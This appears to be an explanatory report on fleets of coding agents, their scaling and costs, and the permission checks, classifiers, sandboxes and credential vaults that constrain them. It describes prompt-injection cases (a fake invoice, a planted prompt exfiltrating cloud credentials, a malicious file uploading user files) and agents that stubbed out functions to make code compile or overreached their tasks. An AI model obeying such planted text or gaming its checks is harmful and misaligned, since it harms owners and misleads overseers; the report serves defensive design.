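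Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). That seems fair. The project showed that hundreds of agents can keep adding to one codebase for a week without wrecking it, but it is much weaker evidence that the job needed hundreds of agents. Before the end of January, Willison (2026) reported that one engineer with one agent had built a solid basic page renderer of 20,000 lines in three days.

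### Cursor revises its design

Later in 2026, Cursor compared its old and new systems by having each rebuild SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or the internet (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). The engineers graded the results on millions of database queries that the agents had never seen. Across four combinations of models, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the queries after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. Every run of the new system eventually reached 100%.

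The difference was starkest when xAI's Grok 4.5 did all the work:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54, with three for SQL | 9 |

The old system looked far busier, but most of its activity was agents getting in each other's way, so commit counts may be a poor measure of a fleet's performance. Cursor says its new system peaks at about 1,000 commits per second, compared with 1,000 per hour for the browser, but the successful Grok run made only about 1,000 commits in two hours.

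The system still has separate planners and workers, as it did in January, and planners still aren't allowed to write code. Lin now thinks the separation helps mainly because it saves context. A single agent has to keep the whole plan in its context window while it works on one small piece, whereas a worker can use the entire window for its piece.

Cursor later stopped having workers resolve merge conflicts, because they tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to give up their own. A neutral agent now resolves them. This partly restores the integrator, but the new agent steps in only when changes conflict, so other work doesn't have to wait for it. Cursor also replaced Git with its own version control system, because Git's locks were too coarse for hundreds of agents.

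The January design allowed some duplicated work on the assumption that it would resolve itself. It didn't in the old SQLite run, where planners that were unaware of each other built the same component in different ways. Planners must now make sure that no two branches of the plan decide the same question. They record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a reference to it that the compiler checks. If two documents contradict each other, another agent reconciles them.

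Files that many agents edited also grew too long, because each agent added a little and none trimmed them. A worker can now flag such a file, and the system blocks further commits to it until an outside agent has split it up.

The agents were still cautious, this time about changing core code, even when it needed to change. Lin thinks they learned this habit from working on human codebases. Cursor now lets them break things on purpose. An agent that changes the core leaves a comment explaining why, and other agents find it when their own code stops compiling.

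Cursor also brought back checking, now with several reviewers that each see different information. One might see the worker's whole transcript, another only the result, and a third only the codebase. They miss different things, so together they catch more than any one would. Lin suspects that this improved quality a lot, but Cursor changed everything at once, so we can't tell from the comparison how much any single part contributed.

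The division of roles also let Cursor mix expensive and cheap models. The rebuild cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles, and $1,339 with Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker. Both runs reached the same final score. Composer's low price explains much of the difference in cost, but the mixed run also needed far fewer tokens, 2.6 billion against 14.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. The prompts may not work as well with every model. Cursor had wanted to use OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model reacted more strongly to emphatic wording and fell into runaway spirals, and Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts for it.

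### Other large fleets

Sumner's translation of Bun, which he described in July 2026, used as many as 64 agents at once. They followed scripts, called dynamic workflows, that Claude had written with Sumner's guidance, and no agent decided how to organise the others during the work. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* explains that such a script can start tens to hundreds of subagents and save its progress in case it is interrupted. Because the plan is in a program rather than a conversation, the agents can't lose track of it as the context fills up.

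Bun's original code was 1,448 files in a language called Zig. For each file, one agent wrote a Rust version, two reviewers looked for faults and a fourth agent applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. None of the code worked at first. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which a script sorted by package and divided among the agents. The agents then worked through the failing tests until Bun's whole existing test suite passed on all six platforms.

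The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He knows of 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. He spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions. At one point, they made the code compile by replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, and he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

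Bun supports Carlini's main lesson that a fleet makes good progress when the job splits into pieces that agents can check separately. Here the pieces came from the files, the error list and the tests. The main risk of a fixed script is that it can keep producing the wrong thing until someone notices, as Sumner had to for Bun.

The hosted products from other companies mostly use a lead agent with subagents. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, a primary agent delegates tasks to subagents that work in parallel, then combines their results. Google (2026) built specialised subagents into Antigravity 2.0, its development platform, and runs their commands in sandboxes. In a demonstration that May, 93 of Google's subagents built a simple operating system in 12 hours for under $1,000 in model fees.

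Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, lets the model decide how to divide the work. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* describes a lead agent that can direct up to 300 subagents through as many as 4,000 steps. Moonshot trained it to learn when and how to divide a job using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says that in large searches this cuts the number of steps that have to happen one after another by a factor of 3 to 4.5. The 300 and the 4,000 are upper limits, so they are little evidence of how well a fleet of that size works. A search is also easier to divide than work on a codebase, because two subagents reading different web pages can't overwrite each other's work.

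Cursor's experience suggests that a fleet working on shared code needs a hierarchy, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found no clear benefit from one. In its experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told simply to form teams, some were given a list of roles to fill, and in others one agent was the chief executive and assigned all the work. The instructions made little difference, but all the games were bad, so a modest benefit from hierarchy would have been hard to see. Anthropic also changed only the prompts, while Cursor built its hierarchy into the software that passes tasks and reports between agents.

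The choice of model mattered much more. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into the shared code, and left most of them unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of theirs merged, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with real work on shared files. If later models share that ability, some of what Cursor built to keep agents from interfering with each other's work may become unnecessary, as context resets did.

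## When more agents help and what they cost

Sixteen agents can finish a job sixteen times as fast as one only if none of them has to wait for another. Most jobs include steps that one agent must do alone, such as choosing the overall design or combining the finished pieces, and adding more agents doesn't shorten those steps.

### Work that can't be split

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the resulting limit. Suppose that a share *s* of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides evenly among *n* agents. A job that takes one agent a day then takes the team *s* days for the sequential part and (1 − *s*)/*n* days for everything else:

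```
speed-up = 1 / ( s + (1 − s)/n )
```

If one agent takes a day to do a job and a fifth of the work is sequential, 16 agents need 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 0.25 days, which makes them four times as fast. A hundred agents would be 4.8 times as fast, and no number of agents could be more than five times as fast.

The formula can also be used to estimate how sequential a job was from how much the agents got done. Cursor's twenty agents spent most of their time waiting for a shared lock and got as much done as two or three, which corresponds to a job that is 30% to 47% sequential. The lock caused this by making the agents take turns. Software projects aren't inherently that sequential, since Cursor later kept hundreds of agents busy on one. Carlini's compiler agents had working locks, but on the Linux kernel they all faced the same bug until he found a way to split up the search.

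According to *Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, two tasks can run at the same time as long as neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. One agent can repair a program's parser while another writes the user guide. But an agent changing a data format conflicts with one writing tests based on that format, even though they edit different files.

In the slides' example project, an agent first has to design an interface. The parser, the guide and the speed tests can then be done at the same time, followed by the integration tests and finally the release. If each of these six tasks takes an hour, one agent needs six hours, three agents need four, and adding a fourth agent would save no more time.

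Even this is optimistic, because Amdahl's law leaves out the time spent on coordination. Agents have to explain tasks to each other, wait for replies and read reports, and sometimes this takes more time than the extra agents save.

### Controlled comparisons of one agent and several

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most with three working agents, and gave them all the same tools and instructions. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and the software simply joined their answers together. "Centralized" teams added a coordinator agent, and "decentralized" teams debated for three rounds. "Hybrid" teams had a coordinator and also let the agents talk to each other.

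The table shows the share of tasks completed on the four larger tests, averaged over the models.

| Test | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

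Across all the tests and team designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%). The large gains in finance and the large losses in Minecraft depended on whether the work could be usefully divided. When a team analyses a company, one agent can read its filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the coordinator combines their findings. A single agent builds a diorite wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite into place and crafting the wall. The teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

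Kim and colleagues also ran two smaller tests with 20 tasks each. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real coding problems, a single agent solved 52% and the teams solved 44% to 51%. On command-line tasks, independent agents matched a single agent, while centralized teams did worse. With so few tasks, gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

The paper's account of token use is inconsistent. It reports that single agents and teams used the same total number of tokens. But it also reports that centralized teams had about the same overall success rate as single agents and only a third as many successes per token, which is impossible if the totals were equal. If the teams used more tokens, some of their gain in finance may have come from the extra tokens, and their losses in Minecraft look even worse.

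Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. A team plausibly has less to add when one agent already does well, and the rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test in the two smaller sets. But the statistical evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. Results from the same test tend to be similar, and when they account for this, the term for the rule in their statistical model is no longer significant (p = 0.105). The term that remains significant shows only that performance is higher on tasks where single agents do well. Workbench is also an exception, because decentralized teams gained three points even though single agents already completed 63% of its tasks.

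The paper also reports that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams. These factors estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

#### Newer models

As models improve, a single agent can do more, so teams might be expected to become less useful. Kim and colleagues checked this on BrowseComp-Plus with three models released in late 2025:

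| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% |

The two Gemini models gained far more from a team than the older models had on the same test. The researchers' formula for choosing a design had picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases with the older models, but it did badly with the three new ones. It picked the hybrid team for all three, and that team scored only 39% to 44%. The finding that some tasks suit teams and others don't has held up better than the formula. By late 2026 even these models were old, and Anthropic's game-building experiment suggests that more recent ones are better at working on shared files.

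### What parallel agents cost

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, gives the figures that developers most often quote. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 sent out subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 to search in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

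According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, so a question that costs $2 to answer with one agent would cost about $7.50 with several. The extra $5.50 is worth spending on a question the single agent can't answer, but not on one it would get right anyway.

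The extra tokens may explain much of the team's advantage. Anthropic found that token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a public web-search test. The company doesn't report how a single agent would have done with the team's token budget, so it's unclear how much of the 90.2% advantage came from teamwork and how much from the extra tokens. Upgrading the model can also help more than adding tokens. Switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

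Speed alone can justify the cost of a team of agents. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running three to five subagents at once and letting each make several searches at a time. But the lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

Early versions also wasted tokens by starting as many as 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic added guidelines to the lead agent's instructions: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents for a comparison, and more than 10 only for complex research.

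Kim and colleagues report "coordination overhead" of 58% to 515%, which they calculate from the number of turns the agents took. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Turns differ in length, so these percentages don't measure cost.

Bigger teams cost more in total even when each agent uses fewer tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents on application development tasks. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which the paper treats as the efficient size, but total use kept rising as the team grew, and the operator pays for the total. The eighth agent is worth adding only if it improves the product or finishes it sooner.

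Operators can save money by giving some agents a cheaper model, but it isn't clear which ones. Cursor used an expensive planner with cheap workers. Kim and colleagues tried both arrangements on web research and found that a weak coordinator with strong subagents did better than the reverse for all three companies' models, but only by two to five points on 100 questions. The work also differed, because a Cursor planner makes design decisions that many workers depend on, while a research coordinator mostly hands out searches.

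### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is the usual reference on why teams of agents go wrong. It identifies 14 types of failure in records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The researchers used grounded theory, which means they drew the categories from the records instead of fixing them beforehand. The labels were consistent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model later labelled a larger set of records, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the full collection at 1,642.

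The 14 types fall into three groups. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which cites a version of the study based on just over 200 records. The definitions follow *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), and the examples apply them to the insurance broker's form.

| Source of failure | Share | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | Agents break the rules of their task or role, or have no rule for when to stop | A subagent with orders only to read the lease also emails the landlord |
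| Coordination | 37% | Agents ignore each other's input, drift off the task or restart a conversation | A subagent reports the 2019 fire, but the lead leaves it out |
| Checking | 21% | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | The lead sends the form without comparing the floor area with the lease |

These shares are approximate. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on handoffs between agents, notes that the latest revision of the study has different percentages. The shares also don't show how many failures happened because the agents worked in a team. Only coordination failures require more than one agent, since a single agent can also break its instructions or skip a check.

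Still, they suggest that better communication between agents would prevent well under half the failures. Anthropic ran into the specification problem when its lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits on its task.

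Coordination can prevent some errors while adding others. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, single agents left out previously established information in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralized teams. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred in 2% of cases with centralized teams and 12% with the more complicated hybrid teams.

Some types of failure depend on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep their own private records. These agents have no shared conversation history to lose, but one may never find out that another has an ability it needs.

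### Checkable work: the Bun rewrite

As with the compiler, a fleet works best when a program can test the results, because each failed test is a separate job for an agent. The agent can also tell when it has finished without asking a lead. If a person had to judge each result instead, the judging would add to the sequential share of the work.

Sumner's translation of the Bun toolkit from Zig to Rust had both advantages. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, they made almost 1.4 million checks. The old program also served as a complete specification, since the new one only had to behave the same way. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

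Before starting the fleet, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a guide for the other agents. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the end, he confirmed that the tests were running, because an agent could have made failures disappear by skipping tests.

Each job took four agents, two of them reviewers, so the 64 agents worked on only 16 jobs at a time. The agents also shared one computer, which ran out of disk space and crashed several times. One slow search command could freeze its disk for minutes. Adding more agents to that computer would probably have made these problems worse.

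The fleet read 5.9 billion tokens at full price and 72 billion from the cache, and it wrote 690 million. At Fable 5.2's current prices, the cached tokens would cost $14,400, compared with $576,000 without caching. The whole job would cost about $89,000 at those prices, excluding any charge for storing the cache. Sumner reported a cost of $165,000.

Sumner measured improvements in the new version of Bun. After building the same test project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one about 0.6. Anthropic uses the new version in Claude Code, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy, which contained an unreleased Bun version number.

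Sumner's comparison with three engineers working for a year is his own estimate, and he works for the company that makes the model. But manual rewrites tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month plan can stretch past two years, because developers keep adding features to the old program and the new one has to catch up. An 11-day rewrite leaves much less time for the old program to change.

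Even these tests missed some faults. The rewrite introduced 19, most of them from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also updated a list of files. Rust removes such checks from the finished version of a program, so the update disappeared too, although the version that developers use for testing still worked. In another, an agent left a placeholder number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

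### Open-ended work

Many jobs have no such test. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance of writing a good research plan. If ten agents each write one and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one plan is good is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A reliable test would let the operator find a good plan whenever there is one. If the operator picks at random instead, the chance of getting a good plan is still one in five, at ten times the cost. Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure is lower than 89%.

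Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on this sort of work using tasks from its own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It judges the results by the standard it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

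The models Epoch compared also preferred their own work to better work by people. Epoch didn't compare team designs, but this is a bad sign for fleets that rely on agents to review each other. A reviewer with the same preferences as the writer may choose the wrong plan from the ten, and adding reviewers that run on the same model may not help.

A fleet can still do the parts of open-ended work that split up easily, such as gathering sources. Anthropic used a language model to grade its research agents' reports for accuracy, citations, completeness and quality of sources, but human testers noticed that early versions kept choosing websites designed to rank highly in search results over better sources, such as academic papers. Anthropic then added advice about source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped.

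## How permissions, sandboxes and stored credentials limit an agent

An agent that can send money or delete files can do lasting damage, especially overnight, when nobody is there to stop it. Operators therefore put several checks between the model's output and the outside world.

Suppose the office's agent can pay bills. One night it receives a fake email, apparently from the insurance broker, that gives new bank details and demands an overdue premium of $6,000. The model treats the email as real and issues a tool call to pay.

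### One payment, check by check

The first check, the model's own judgement, has already failed. The model could have noticed that the bank details had changed and left the bill for the morning. Recent models resist most tricks of this kind. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The figure rose to 5% or 6% when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. Attackers can make many attempts against an agent with a public email address.

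The tool call then reaches the harness, which can apply a fixed rule, such as holding every payment above $500. Ordinary code compares the amount with the limit, so the rule works whatever the model has concluded. The harness can also pass the call to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the action is acceptable. If the rule or the classifier refers the payment to the owner, the owner decides in the morning.

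If the agent makes the payment by running a command, the sandbox blocks the connection unless the bank's address is on the list of allowed destinations. It doesn't check who gets the money. Finally, the bank can refuse the payment because the payee is new or the amount is over the account's daily limit.

| Check | When it stops the payment | Does it still work if the model is misled? |
|---|---|---|
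| Model's judgement | The model doubts the email | No |
| Fixed rule in the harness | The amount is over the limit | Yes |
| Classifier in the harness | It finds no sign that the owner wanted the payment | Usually, but it makes mistakes |
| Owner's approval | The owner checks the bank details | Yes, unless the email fools the owner too |
| Sandbox | The bank isn't an allowed destination | Yes, but it ignores the purpose of the payment |
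| Bank | The payee or amount breaks the account's rules | Yes |

In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the model to read the file containing the employee's cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the request came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections reliably stop this kind of attack.

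### Why people approve almost everything

The simplest safeguard is to ask a person before every risky step. Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as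 approval fatigue.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six commands that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. The testers weren't risking their own code, and an owner would probably be more careful with real files or money. But that doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, and a busy owner may see hundreds of prompts.

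People also switch off permission prompts when they appear too often. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern at OpenAI, where Codex users gave the agent full access to avoid the interruptions.

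When an always-on agent asks for permission at two in the morning, the job also stops until somebody wakes up. Prompts work better when they are rare and cover something bigger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users will reject plans over taste rather than safety, but the rejections show that people do read them. An owner who sees only one request a week is more likely to notice that a $6,000 payment is going to a new account.

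### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, gives most of these decisions to a classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as text search, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control can undo them. The classifier checks most other actions before they run, including commands, web requests and the creation of subagents. The user's narrow permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

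The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in them. For the fake premium, the classifier would see the owner's request to fill in a form, followed by a call to send $6,000. Nothing the owner wrote authorizes the payment, so the classifier should block it without reading the email. The drawback is that the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

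The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the second stage reasons through the same material step by step. It compares the action with more than twenty rules on things like irreversible deletion, disabling logs, searching for passwords and changing shared systems without review. Then it looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. If the agent has put a command inside a script, the classifier is instructed to judge what the script would do.

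Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent overreaching | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

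The second stage cuts false alarms from about one in 12 to one in 250, but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the classifier wrongly allowed an action, it had identified the danger but mistakenly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

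When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a tool result with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to retry once. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person. If it runs without a user interface, as many overnight jobs do, it shuts down instead.

When a lead agent delegates a task to a subagent, the lead's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the lead requested looks authorised inside the subagent. The classifier therefore also checks each task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user wanted. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and attaches a warning to the result if something looks wrong.

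Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built attacks that got past it, and Anthropic responded by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. It is now meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks.

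Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven rejections, so a person had to deal with three requests instead of 720. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer never examines actions the sandbox already permits. Loosening the sandbox's settings therefore also reduces the number of actions that get reviewed.

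Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the two products under attack. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence for Anthropic's classifier, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks off. The benefit of a reviewer is easier to see in the OpenAI results, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time without one. OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review since the test.

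### What a sandbox blocks

A classifier judges actions one at a time, while a sandbox limits what any of them can reach. Claude Code has a sandbox that the operating system enforces around each command and every process the command starts. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists what a command can do inside it under the default settings:

- **Write files** only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.
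- **Read files** on most of the machine, including those that hold passwords and keys.
- **Use the network** only through a proxy, a program that relays each connection after checking the destination against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty.
- **Read environment variables**, the settings that a program inherits when it starts, including any secrets in them.

The loose limit on reading lets a command open the owner's keys, but the network limit leaves it nowhere to send them. Adding a domain to the allowed list weakens this protection, so an owner who allows network access should also block access to the files that hold credentials.

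The sandbox covers only commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do local connectors to other programs. An owner who blocks commands from reading a file must separately block the file-reading tool from reading it. Still, most commands can run in the sandbox without approval, and Anthropic found that it cut permission prompts by 84%.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Anthropic chose this stronger barrier because office workers can't be expected to judge whether code is safe. The code can reach only the folders that the user shares. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Either setting prevents the agent from deleting files in that folder, even if the model is misled.

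Allowing an agent to reach a server can also let it send data to an attacker's account there. Cowork's virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's servers for the product to work. An outsider showed that a malicious file in the shared folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

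Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that machine's own session token. The company now recommends treating each allowed domain as permission to use every function available there. By that standard, if an owner allows the bank's domain so the agent can check a balance, the owner has also allowed payments, unless something else prevents them.

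### Credentials that the agent never sees

An agent needs credentials to use a mailbox or a bank account, and anyone who steals them can use them. In the first version of Anthropic's Managed Agents, the model's code ran in the same container as its access tokens, so an attacker only had to persuade the model to read them. With the tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions. Giving each token fewer powers would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic didn't want to rely on a guess about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. Instead, it moved the tokens out of the sandbox and put most of them in a vault, a separate encrypted store.

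When the agent sends an email through a connector, the credential stays on the far side of a proxy:

1. The model issues a tool call to send the email.
2. The proxy receives the call, along with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses that token to fetch the mailbox credential from the vault.
4. The proxy sends the request to the mail service and returns the result.

The harness never gets the credential either. Some command-line programs need a key in their environment, so the sandbox contains only a placeholder for them. Anthropic attaches the real key as the request leaves for the network, and only if the request is going to a domain that the developer has approved for that key. An attacker who tricks the agent into publishing the placeholder gets useless text. If the developer replaces a key in the vault, running sessions use the new one from their next request.

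The vault stops an attacker from stealing the credential and using it from another computer next month, but the agent can still do everything the credential allows. An agent that never sees the mailbox password can still send a thousand emails from the mailbox. The proxy will also put through a payment to the fake broker just as it would to the real one, so tonight's $6,000 is as much at risk as before.

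### Narrow permissions, separate accounts and budgets

The owner therefore has to limit what the agent can access. To complete the insurance form, the agent needs to read one folder and write a draft, so it doesn't need permission to send mail or delete files. Permissions should also expire, because an owner who shares the tax folder for one job in March may have forgotten by November that an always-on agent still has access to it. Cowork gives each session its own token with reduced powers, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's login.

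An agent can also have its own accounts. OpenAI lists agent identity among the measures it uses for its persistent agents, alongside sandboxing and automatic review. 1Password, which sells a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. The customer then gave the agent a separate computer and set up an email address and a password account for it, much as a company would for a new employee. The owner can then share one document or password at a time with the agent, and can close its accounts without losing their own. Records at the outside service also show whether the owner or the agent took a given action.

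Limits on spending and on the rate of actions cap the damage from whatever gets past the other checks. A limit of $500 per payment still lets an agent spend $6,000 in twelve payments, so the account also needs a daily limit. If something goes wrong at 11 p.m., an agent allowed to send 20 emails an hour could send 160 before its owner wakes up at 7 a.m. A cap of 30 a day instead would reduce that number, but if the count resets at midnight, the agent could still send 60 overnight, 30 before midnight and 30 after.

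A fleet of 100 agents with a $50 limit each can spend $5,000, so the operator also needs a shared limit. The harness or the outside service has to track the spending, because compaction can drop a budget that exists only in the agent's prompt, and an attacker can override it.

### How the defaults compare

Most of these protections are available to anyone who sets them up, so much depends on a product's default settings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, notes that Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026. A product that has a sandbox may not turn it on by default.

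| Product | Where commands run by default | Another important default |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (April 2026) | In a sandbox | The user approves anything that crosses its boundary |
| Claude Cowork (May 2026) | In a virtual machine | The code can reach only the folders the user shares |
| Claude Code (December 2026) | On the owner's machine, with no sandbox | On Pro, Max and Team plans, a classifier reviews risky actions |
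| OpenClaw 2.0 (August 2026) | On the owner's machine, with no sandbox | Setup refuses to open the program to a network without a login |

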